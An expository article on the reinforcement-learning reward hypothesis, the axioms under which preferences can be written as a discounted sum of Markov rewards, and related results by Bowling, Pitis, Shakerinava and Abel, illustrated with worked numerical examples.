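# The reward hypothesis, and whether reward is a physical signal or an abstraction

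## What the reward hypothesis says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called reward in return, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated an assumption behind this approach, now known as the reward hypothesis. It says that people can treat anything they mean by a goal or a purpose as the maximisation of a running total of reward.

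Engineers mostly use the reward hypothesis as a convenient way to specify a task, such as winning at chess or keeping a pole upright, by deciding which events get a positive number and which get a negative one. As a claim about goals in general, it is much bolder. Computer scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how widely it applies and what "reward" refers to in a brain or a machine.

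### Agent, environment and return

The usual starting point is the account of an agent and its environment in *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's best-known textbook. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a description of the new state, Sₜ₊₁. Sutton and Barto assume that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future, which makes the problem a Markov decision process.

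Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the body, so a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and sense organs count as part of the environment. They also place the computation of reward in the environment, even though it presumably happens inside the body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed.

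A small exercise from the textbook shows how the remaining terms fit together. It has three states, here named Top, Left and Right. From Top, the agent can go left or right, and from either side it can only return to Top. Going left earns a reward of 1 and returning earns 0, while going right earns 0 and returning earns 2.

A policy is a rule that selects actions given the state. Policies can involve chance, but only two here do not: always go left, or always go right. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, and since this task never ends, a plain sum would grow without limit. Sutton and Barto therefore weight later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

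Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite. An agent that starts from Top and always goes left receives the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a return of 1/(1 − γ²). If it always goes right, it receives 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, with a return of 2γ/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Return, always left | Return, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
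| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 |

The better policy changes at γ = 0.5, although the rewards are the same in every row. The specification therefore needs the discount factor as well as the rewards to determine what the agent should do here.

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always going right, Top has a value of 9.47 and Right has a value of 10.53. The value of Right is the reward of 2 earned on the way back plus 0.9 times the value of Top, and the value of Top is 0 plus 0.9 times the value of Right. This relation between the value of a state and the values of its successors is the Bellman equation. Many learning algorithms work by reducing the difference between the equation's two sides, which is called the temporal-difference error.

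Reward and value are easy to confuse. Going right from Top earns no immediate reward, yet it is the better move when γ is 0.9. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is almost certainly not rewarding in itself but has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

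In their version of the hypothesis, Sutton and Barto describe maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which they call reward. They propose that "all of what we mean" by a goal or a purpose can be "well thought of" in these terms. Nearly every phrase in this definition commits them to a particular claim.

The scope of "all of what we mean" depends on what counts as a goal, and researchers use the word in different ways. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that one traditional use of "goal" in reinforcement learning refers to maximising return. If that were the only use, the hypothesis would be true by definition and so uninformative.

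*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes another reading that makes the reward hypothesis trivially true. If the goal is for the agent to follow one particular policy, with a fixed action for each state, then a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other ensures that this policy maximises reward. But whoever writes that reward function must already know what the agent should do in every state, so the reward only restates the instructions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects on similar grounds to defining a goal as a behaviour, because the agent would then need intelligence for little more than carrying out that behaviour.

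Both papers favor treating a goal as a preference relation, a ranking that specifies, for any two outcomes, which is at least as good as the other. For Bowling and colleagues, the outcomes are histories (sequences of observations and actions) or probability distributions over histories. The ranking does not refer to the environment. It specifies which histories are desirable, and the environment determines which are possible. This reading gives the hypothesis real content, but it excludes any goal whose elements cannot be compared, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who finds that justice and mercy cannot be ranked against each other, which is different from being indifferent between them, does not have the required kind of preference relation. The ranking must meet several further conditions before a sum of rewards can reproduce it.

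"Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase in the sentence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan think the hypothesis was originally meant to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done for choice under risk. Read that way, it implies nothing about whether an agent represents reward internally or aims at it. Bowling and colleagues replace the phrase with an exact test, which requires that for any preference relation there exist a reward function and a discount function that rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. This is much stricter than requiring agreement on the best policy. The scheme of +1 and −1 above identifies the best policy, but it can penalise two harmless departures from that policy more than one disastrous departure.

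Sutton and Barto defend the word "well" on practical grounds. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding them in proportion to forward motion, and to escape from mazes by giving them a reward of −1 for every step spent inside. For chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Such successes show that the method is flexible but don't rule out exceptions, and the textbook invites readers to look for some. It also warns that it may be easy to choose the wrong reward. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game, so the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

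Because the hypothesis is stated in terms of "expected value", it averages over chance. Suppose the trip back from Right gave a reward of either 0 or 4, decided by a fair coin toss, instead of a certain 2. Every policy would have the same expected return as before, so maximising that return would give no reason to avoid the gamble. A designer who wanted the agent to avoid it would have to change the rewards, and whether that is always possible is disputed.

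Sutton's wording does not say whether the "cumulative sum" is discounted. Bowling and colleagues read it broadly, allowing a discount factor from 0 to 1 that can vary with each transition. This lets one definition cover tasks that end, tasks that continue with discounting, and tasks where only the long-run average counts. To compare sums that grow forever, they count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as large at every step from some point onwards. In the three-state example with no discounting, always going left is ahead after one step, by 1 to 0. Always going right leads by 2 to 1 after two steps, the policies are level at 2 after three, and going right stays ahead from then on. Going right is therefore the better policy, even though both totals are infinite in the limit.

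How rewards are summed can matter as much as the rewards themselves. Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster.

The word "received" leaves open who can see the reward. Bowling and colleagues separate two cases. With subjective goals, the reward is part of the agent's observation or can be computed from it by the agent. With objective goals, an outside observer, typically the designer, supplies the reward. The second case is common in practice, since the person with the purpose is usually not the machine that learns. In both cases, the word "received" restricts what can count as reward. If reward could depend on the entire history, a theorist could always define it as the change in how good the history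 is, but an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. Much of the technical work therefore concerns Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience.

Finally, the reward is "scalar", meaning a single number. In Sutton and Barto's examples, states and actions are often long lists of readings and settings, but the reward is always one number. Their can-collecting robot gets 1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels out three cans. Another robot gets 1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. The designer must give every concern a weight and add them all into one total, and critics of the hypothesis doubt that all goals can be put in this form.

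### Sutton, Littman and the 2004 wording

The sources do not fully agree on who proposed the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues attribute it to Sutton in their paper. Taha writes that Sutton put it forward in 2004, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and Haas. In the historical notes to their textbook, however, Sutton and Barto write that the computer scientist Michael Littman suggested it in a personal communication. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), whose co-authors include Littman, call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Bowling and colleagues also credit both men in their conference slides. It seems fairest to credit the idea to both and date the familiar wording to Sutton's 2004 page.

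Littman later gave a guest lecture on the hypothesis for an online course. According to a student's notes on it (Bochman (2022), in *Markov Decision Processes*), he introduced the hypothesis by adding a third option to the proverb about giving a man a fish or teaching him to fish, which is to give him a need for fish and let him work out the rest. He listed several sources of rewards, including direct programming, human feedback and inference from examples of good behaviour. He thought that maximising a cumulative sum fits poorly with risk aversion and with wanting varied behaviour. He also observed that we don't associate single-minded pursuit of a goal with good people, and that good people may need time to find out which goals they ought to have. If the notes are accurate, one of the two people behind the hypothesis did not regard it as settled.

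### "Reward is enough" as a separate claim

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, is often mentioned alongside the reward hypothesis, but its subject is where intelligence comes from. Researchers had tended to explain each ability by its own goal, such as parsing and sentiment analysis for language, picking out objects for perception, and equilibrium among several agents for social intelligence. The paper proposes that one generic objective, maximising reward, could drive behaviour that exhibits most or all of these abilities. For example, to keep a kitchen clean in a varied world, a robot would need to perceive, remember, plan and perhaps talk to people, and the same reward would favour each of those abilities.

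Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as reward. "Reward is enough" (2021) argues that maximizing a simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence. Either claim could be true without the other. Every goal might have a matching reward function, yet learning language from those rewards by trial and error might take impossibly long. A simple reward might also produce general intelligence even if some goals have no matching reward function. An example of such a goal would therefore count against Sutton's hypothesis but not against the 2021 claim.

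The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because the older one can serve as a premise in an argument with a similar conclusion. Bowling and colleagues combine it with a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If all goals amount to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. This inference depends on McCarthy's definition, and "solving" here means finding methods that actually maximise reward, whatever those methods are. It does not show that any existing method will do so.

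### Four things called reward

People use the word "reward" for at least four different things, and the hypothesis does not need all of them.

In ordinary speech a reward is an object or an event, such as a piece of food, a word of praise or, for the can-collecting robot, a can. In reinforcement learning it is more often a signal, the number that the learner receives at each step. A machine's designer arranges for this number, but it is unclear where an animal's would come from. Haas discusses this problem, which Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. Nothing outside an animal scores its actions, and it is not obvious that animals have any channel for receiving scores apart from the ordinary senses. An animal tastes an apple and has to settle for itself what the taste is worth. Haas mentions two proposals. Evolution may have equipped animals with mechanisms that turn certain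 sensations into signals of pleasure. People may also adopt their own targets, such as getting married or going to graduate school, so that reward reflects how far they still have to go. She leaves open how the assignment of reward works.

Taha reports from the 2023 discussion that pleasure and pain are distinct from reward, though they often coincide with it. Sutton and Haas differed over the exact relation. Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for the sake of later success. This example does not quite establish the distinction, because one could just as well describe the pain as a negative reward that later rewards outweigh.

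A reward function is a rule in a mathematical model that assigns a number to each experience, and it can exist on paper without any device to compute it. A theorist may also write a single R to summarise many processes. For example, a biologist modelling an animal that is hungry, cold and wary might use one number for the joint effect of all three conditions on what the animal learns, without supposing that any one nerve carries it. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx draws a different distinction, in which reward signals are evidence about a more basic value that a mind tries to achieve.

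As Bowling and colleagues state it, the hypothesis claims that a reward function and a discount function exist for any goal one might name. The word "received" adds the requirement that the agent, or an outside observer, can work out the reward from the agent's experience. No rewarding object has to be present, and no single wire or group of neurons has to carry the total. The reward can be a theorist's summary, as long as it gives one number per step. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan state the hypothesis in terms of a designer's goal and a learning agent that maximises a reward signal. Such an agent needs more than the existence of a reward function, because something has to deliver the numbers to it while it learns.

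## When preferences can be written as a sum of rewards

Bowling and colleagues identified which goals can be expressed as a reward function. They treat a goal as a preference relation and prove that rewards depending only on the latest experience can reproduce its ranking if, and only if, the relation satisfies five axioms. Four of these come from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which concerns time.

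### From ranked histories to ranked policies

In this setting, a transition is one observation and the action the agent takes in response. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, and the empty history, ε, has none. Because chance plays a part, the goal also includes a ranking of probability distributions over histories. Economists call such distributions lotteries.

A policy in a given environment produces a lottery over histories of each length. Bowling and colleagues apply the same rule to these lotteries as to sums of reward, so only the ranking from some length onwards counts. Someone who gives up wages to train as a doctor may have the worse history for ten years, but training still counts as the better policy if it is preferred at every length after that.

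The rule leaves some policies unranked. For example, when the goal is to maximise an undiscounted total, it does not rank a policy that earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on against one that earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on.

| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total under A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Total under B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A leads after every odd number of steps and B after every even number, forever, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. This is not a tie, since in a tie each would be at least as good as the other. The totals settle every comparison between histories, and comparisons fail only when the goal is extended from histories to policies.

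Bowling and colleagues prove that if one policy has a higher average reward per step than another, its total eventually becomes higher and stays higher, because its lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This result does not rank A and B, since both average 1. With a constant discount factor γ below 1, A's total would be higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

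The gap does not undermine the theorem, because the rewards leave the same pair unranked. But a designer could not use those rewards to choose between A and B. David Abel, who co-wrote the paper, and Mark Ho have since described the rule as one natural choice among others (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026).

### The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

The axioms are easiest to see with a choice between fruit and chocolate, which is how Bowling and colleagues introduce several of them.

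**Completeness** requires that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or likes them equally. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom, but someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates it. Bowling and colleagues point to a version of utility theory without this axiom, which Robert Aumann developed in 1962.

**Transitivity** requires that someone who ranks an apple at least as high as a banana, and a banana at least as high as chocolate, also ranks the apple at least as high as the chocolate. If she strictly preferred the chocolate to the apple, her ranking would be circular, and no assignment of numbers could match it.

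**Independence.** Suppose she prefers an apple to a banana and can choose between two coins with the same weighting. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. She must prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* argues for this using a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she would rather have the apple.

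Theorists were slow to accept independence, and goals that involve constraints or aversion to risk can violate it. But without some condition like it, an optimal policy may not exist. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an environment can have no optimal policy even when the ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and that a further condition, consistency, guarantees one.

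**Continuity** requires that, if she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting the banana for certain and a lottery that gives the apple with probability p and the chocolate otherwise. The axiom fails for anyone who regards an outcome as infinitely bad. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an agent that would reject any lottery with even a tiny chance of a critically unsafe outcome in favour of any safe one. No value of p would make this agent indifferent, so a single number per outcome cannot represent its ranking of lotteries.

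Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function u gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs these numbers from break-even points.

For example, suppose transition x is eating an apple and y is eating a banana, so xy is an apple followed by a banana. Suppose a person likes two apples best of all the options here, and we set u(ε) = 0 and u(xx) = 3. If she is indifferent between one apple and a two-thirds chance of two apples, with nothing otherwise, then u(x) = 2. If she likes a banana as much as a one-third chance of two apples, then u(y) = 1. If she likes an apple followed by a banana as much as a five-sixths chance of two apples, then u(xy) = 2.5.

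The choice of 0 and 3 was arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Abel and Ho conclude that a particular utility or reward, such as 7, has meaning only as part of a scheme that represents a ranking.

### If reward may depend on the whole history

The four axioms put a value on complete histories, whereas the reward hypothesis requires a number at each step. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, getting from one to the other takes a single line. The reward for a transition t after a history h is the amount by which t improves the history:

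r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means h followed by t. In the fruit example, the first apple gives a reward of 2. A second apple gives 3 − 2 = 1, while a banana after an apple gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Adding up these rewards cancels every intermediate utility and leaves the utility of the full history, since u(ε) = 0. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards therefore equals the expected utility at every length, so the rewards rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

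Bowling and colleagues accept that their version of the reward hypothesis holds trivially in this case. It still isn't true of every goal, because the four axioms exclude people who cannot compare certain outcomes, whose preferences run in circles, or who regard some outcome as infinitely bad. For the remaining goals, the rewards add no information to the utilities. Whoever writes down the rewards must already have valued every possible history, and with only two kinds of transition there are 1,024 histories of length ten. A limited agent may also lack the memory that such rewards require, so they are of little help to a designer who wants a usable specification. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a Markov reward exists.

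The two cases are closer than they look, because much depends on what counts as the latest experience. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes how to build the relevant parts of the past into the agent's internal state. Two histories share an internal state if they end in the same external state and lead to the same ranking of every future policy. Preferences over what comes next then depend only on the internal state. If a person's taste depends only on the last fruit she ate, a few internal states are enough. But Pitis notes that in the worst case there may be uncountably many, even when the environment has finitely many states, which again places a burden on memory.

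### Temporal γ-indifference

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which limits how much an experience can change the comparison between possible futures. Take any transition t and any two lotteries over histories, A and B. If t comes first, the difference in utility between A and B may shrink or stay the same, but it must do so by a factor γ(t) that does not depend on A or B:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

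This factor, from 0 to 1, turns out to be the variable discount factor.

An axiom about preferences should not mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues express this condition as an indifference between lotteries. They use the fact that people can reveal how strong a preference is by accepting or declining a coin toss. If someone is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). She therefore prefers A to B by exactly as much as she prefers C to D. Uneven odds can express a ratio between two differences in the same way. Temporal γ-indifference requires her to be indifferent between these two lotteries:

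- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B alone.
- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A alone.

When γ(t) = 1, the odds in each lottery are even. Let A be a holiday, B a dental operation and t a day of waiting. The first lottery is then a coin toss between a delayed holiday and an immediate operation, and the second is a coin toss between a delayed operation and an immediate holiday. Someone with a discount factor of 1 is indifferent between the lotteries, however much she prefers holidays to dentistry. An impatient person, whose discount factor is below 1, would choose the second.

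When γ(t) = 0, she is indifferent between t followed by A and t followed by B, so nothing after t matters to her. Checkmate is an example, because it ends the game.

### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there exist a reward function r and a discount function γ, with values from 0 to 1, such that the expected value of u represents the ranking, where u(ε) = 0 and

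u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a history is thus the reward for its first transition plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is a discounted sum of rewards whose discount factor can change at each step. Its average over the histories a policy produces is the policy's expected return up to that length. The goal and the rewards therefore give the same ranking of lotteries, and hence of policies.

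To derive the equation from the axioms, begin with the utility function that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides, with u(ε) set to 0. Define the reward for a transition as the utility of the history that contains only that transition, so that r(t) = u(t). Now apply temporal γ-indifference with a history h as A and the empty history as B. Because the two lotteries are equally good, they have the same expected utility:

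[u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε)] / (1 + γ(t)) = [u(t) + γ(t)u(h)] / (1 + γ(t))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t), and replacing u(ε) with 0 and u(t) with r(t), gives the equation in the theorem.

In the other direction, suppose that the equation holds. The first four axioms follow at once, since any ranking by expected utility satisfies them. For the fifth, rearrange the equation so that r(t) stands alone. For any two histories h₁ and h₂,

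u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = r(t) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂)

If we move the terms with a minus sign to the opposite sides and divide by 1 + γ(t), the two sides become the expected utilities of the two lotteries in the axiom. A person who ranks lotteries by expected utility is therefore indifferent between them.

The proof is short because the axiom is so close to the equation. Bowling and colleagues have arguably only restated the conclusion in terms of lotteries, but people can test the restatement by asking whether a given person or designer is indifferent between such lotteries.

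The theorem also makes the discount factor part of the goal, although engineers often treat it as a setting to adjust. The ranking determines how heavily to discount after each transition. To extend the result to goals that a designer has for an agent, Bowling and colleagues let histories contain the designer's observations instead of the agent's.

### A ranking that passes and one that fails

The fruit example has u(x) = 2, u(y) = 1, u(xx) = 3 and u(xy) = 2.5. The reward for an apple is the utility of a single apple, so r(x) = 2. Two apples are then enough to find its discount factor:

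3 = 2 + γ(x) × 2, so γ(x) = 0.5

One equation with one unknown will always give some answer, so the factor needs to be tested on another history. It also works for an apple followed by a banana, which should be worth 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The two lotteries in the axiom also have the same expected utility. With γ(x) = 0.5, a two-thirds chance of xx and a one-third chance of y has an expected utility of 2⅓, and so does a two-thirds chance of xy and a one-third chance of x.

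Similarly, r(y) = 1. These four utilities don't determine γ(y), because none of them is for a history that continues after a banana. If u(yx) = 2, then γ(y) is also 0.5. The two rewards and two discount factors then determine the value of every sequence of apples and bananas, whatever its length.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that works similarly. It sorts single transitions and repeated pairs such as xx by preference, searches for break-even odds to place them on a scale, and computes the rewards and discount factors from the results. The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of possible transitions. Repeated pairs are not enough when a transition has a utility of exactly 0, because repeating it also gives 0 whatever the discount factor. The second step must then be a different transition.

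Now suppose the person likes variety and values an apple followed by a banana at 3.2, with the other three utilities unchanged. Each comparison then implies a different discount factor for the apple.

| Comparison | Equation | Implied γ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples | 3 = 2 + 2γ(x) | 0.5 |
| An apple, then a banana | 3.2 = 2 + γ(x) | 1.2 |
| The difference between these histories | 3 − 3.2 = γ(x)(2 − 1) | −0.2 |

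Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana when she has eaten nothing, but a banana to an apple when she has just eaten an apple. Multiplying the difference in value between the two fruits by a discount from 0 to 1 can shrink or remove it but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward represents her goal. One of the counterexamples that Abel and colleagues published in 2021 violates the fifth axiom in a similar way.

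Her preferences are reasonable and satisfy the first four axioms. A reward that can depend on the history represents them, with 1 for a banana eaten first and 1.2 for a banana eaten after an apple. The fifth axiom excludes them because how much she values a banana depends on what she ate before, which the description of the latest transition omits.

A ranking can also fail without any reversal. Suppose that u(xy) is 2.8. After one apple she still prefers another apple to a banana, as she did at the start. But at the start she is indifferent between a banana and an even chance of an apple or nothing. After an apple she strictly prefers the banana, which is worth 2.8, to the even chance, which is worth 2.5. The implied discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, which again conflict. What she has already received must not change the relative strengths of her preferences or their order.

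### Variable discounting, memorylessness and additivity

Bowling and colleagues took their variable discount factor from Martha White, who proposed it in 2017 for practical reasons. Pitis argued two years later that rational agents may actually need it. His main example is an agent that walks along the side of a cliff for ever, on one of three parallel paths. It can drop to the next path down but cannot climb back up. He assigns these utilities:

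| Starting path | Behaviour | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay for ever | 100 |
| Middle | Drop at once | 80 |
| Middle | Take one more step, then drop | 70 |
| Middle | Stay for ever | 0 |
| High | Drop to the middle, then to the low path | 70 |
| High | Take one more step, then do the same | 60 |
| High | Stay for ever | 50 |

If the discount factor γ is constant, the reward for one step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because that step comes before a course of action worth 80 and the two together are worth 70. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle step's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), which is positive for any γ below 1, so staying in the middle for ever must be worth more than staying high for ever. But Pitis assigns a utility of 0 to staying in the middle for ever and 50 to staying high for ever.

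The contradiction disappears if each path has its own discount factor. A step along the high path can earn 25 with a factor of 0.5, so staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step along the middle path can earn 0 with a factor of 0.875. The seven axioms that Pitis proposes for rational planning allow these utilities.

Four of the seven conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's in a slightly different form. The other three concern planning. An agent should be indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour from its current state. Its ranking of plans should be the same just before and after it takes an action. If it follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility should approach that of following the first policy forever as n grows. Pitis calls this last condition horizon continuity. It ensures that events in the distant future stop mattering,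 so it excludes endless undiscounted totals like those of A and B above.

Pitis applies these axioms to pairs of a state and a policy, because he thinks a history alone leaves out what might have happened. A driver who runs a red light and meets no other car has the same history as one who runs it knowing the road is closed. Bowling and colleagues rank histories, but their comparison of policies still accounts for the danger, since crashes appear in the lottery that a reckless policy produces.

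Unlike Bowling and colleagues, Pitis allows discount factors above 1 for particular actions. In a variant of the cliff example, each step along the high path has a factor of 1.2 and earns 25, but half the time the agent slips to the middle path, where the best course is worth 80. The utility U of trying to stay high then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The result is finite because the agent almost certainly slips eventually. Earlier economists kept the factor at or below 1 because they assumed an agent could repeat an action forever, which would make utilities grow without limit if the factor were higher. Pitis replies that some repetitions are impossible, such as making the same opening move over and over in a chess game, and that nobody needs preferences about them.

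In the fruit example, a γ(x) of 1.2 would fit u(xy) = 3.2 if two apples were worth 4.4 instead of 3. Pitis would count that ranking as consistent, but Bowling and colleagues' theorem would not cover it. Their assumption that γ(x) is at most 1 is therefore a substantive restriction on goals.

Pitis also shows that the problem is much easier if the rewards only need to identify the best policy. For any constant γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, exactly one reward function makes the best policy's value equal its true utility in every state and for every first action. In the cliff example, this reward function correctly makes the agent drop to the low path as soon as possible, but it wrongly ranks staying in the middle above staying high. Pitis considers this a potentially serious problem, since a learner may never find the best policy and would then have to choose among flawed ones.

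*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* derived a similar equation more simply in 2022. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom, memorylessness, to the standard four, in place of Pitis's three planning axioms and his assumption that preferences ignore the past. If an agent prefers one lottery over futures to another, memorylessness requires it to keep that preference after any history that leads to the same starting point. They prove that the five axioms hold exactly when each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that a history starting with t is worth r(t) plus m(t) times the value of the rest. The multiplier acts as a discount factor but can exceed 1.

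Without memorylessness, an agent may have to remember how it reached its current state. Suppose it can reach a middle state by either of two routes and must then choose between two exits. If its preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, it might prefer one exit after the first route and the other after the second. With memorylessness, and in a world where the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that the values of endless policies exist.

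The multipliers can rank a better route followed by a better exit below a worse route followed by a worse exit. Suppose the first route earns 2 and has a multiplier of 0.1, the second earns 1 and has a multiplier of 1, and the two exits are worth 5 and 4. The better route and exit are together worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, and the worse route and exit are worth 1 + 4 = 5. To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh introduce a stronger axiom, additivity, under which each part of a history contributes the same amount whatever precedes it. Every multiplier then equals 1, and the value of a history is the sum of its rewards. The designer can still reproduce constant discounting by adding a chance that the task ends. For example, a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step has the same effect on expected totals as a γ of 0.9.

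Their strictest axiom requires an agent to care only about where it starts and ends. This suits chess or tennis, where only the result counts, but not diving or gymnastics, where judges score the whole performance. The value of a history is then a number attached to its final state minus a number attached to its first. The everyday idea of a goal, a state to reach, is a very special case of this scheme.

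Temporal γ-indifference connects these results. Given the first four axioms, it is equivalent to additivity when every γ(t) is fixed at 1. Bowling and colleagues state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is above 0. When γ(t) is 0, all futures after t become equally good, whereas the 2022 form of memorylessness preserves any strict preference between them. Shakerinava and colleagues removed this mismatch in 2025 by allowing for terminal events, after which nothing makes a difference.

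### Whether human preferences satisfy the axioms

Many people's choices do not fit these axioms. Bowling and colleagues cite extensive work by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Philip Johnson-Laird on how human behaviour departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. They also give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, on the hundredth day, would rather take the $100 than wait a day for $110. Pitis cites a review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, who found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour.

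Bowling and colleagues argue that the theorem can still cover the goals of people whose choices break the axioms, because a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A chess player who blunders, for example, still wants to win. Pitis similarly explains violations of rationality as a necessary result of limited powers of reasoning.

The reply works well for mistakes that people would correct if someone pointed them out, but less well for preferences that survive reflection. For human goals, the obvious evidence for a preference relation is what people choose and what they say they prefer. If those choices and statements still conflict after careful thought, calling the conflict an error assumes that a consistent goal lies behind them, which is the point in dispute. For the $100 and the $110, it isn't obvious whether the earlier or the later choice would be the mistake.

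Bowling and colleagues defend one of the principles that this person violates, sequential consistency. Under this principle, if one way of continuing a possible history serves a goal better than another, it must still do so once that history has occurred. They think sequential consistency is much harder to reject than independence, which implies it. Their view is plausible for a goal such as winning a game, but less clearly so for a person whose wants change over time. She may be better described as having different goals at different times.

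Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result presumes that goals can be expressed rationally, so it does not show that any particular person's goals can be. This matters when inferring a reward function from human behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns that the inferred function may be inadequate unless the person's preferences are known to satisfy the axioms, including additivity where the model uses a plain sum.

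*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) considers agents whose own choices are partly random. It applies the standard axioms only to randomness from the environment and uses Pitis's theorem to derive rewards and discount factors for fixed plans. The axioms alone do not determine how an agent should value its own unpredictable choices, so extending the equation to points where the agent has yet to choose requires a separate assumption.

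## Tasks that no reward on the given states can express

Bowling and colleagues define goals without referring to an environment. In practice, a designer often starts with an environment whose states are already fixed, such as the cells of a grid, and must assign rewards to them. In 2021, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks in this setting have no suitable Markov reward, and devised a procedure that finds one whenever one exists. Adding memory to the state can fix many of these failures, but it gives the agent more states to learn about.

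### Three ways to describe a task

Abel and colleagues imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must choose a reward function that gets Bob, a learner that maximises reward, to do it. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and its transition probabilities, start state and discount factor are fixed. Rewards must be Markov, so they can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, compare them by expected return from the start state, and leave aside how quickly Bob learns.

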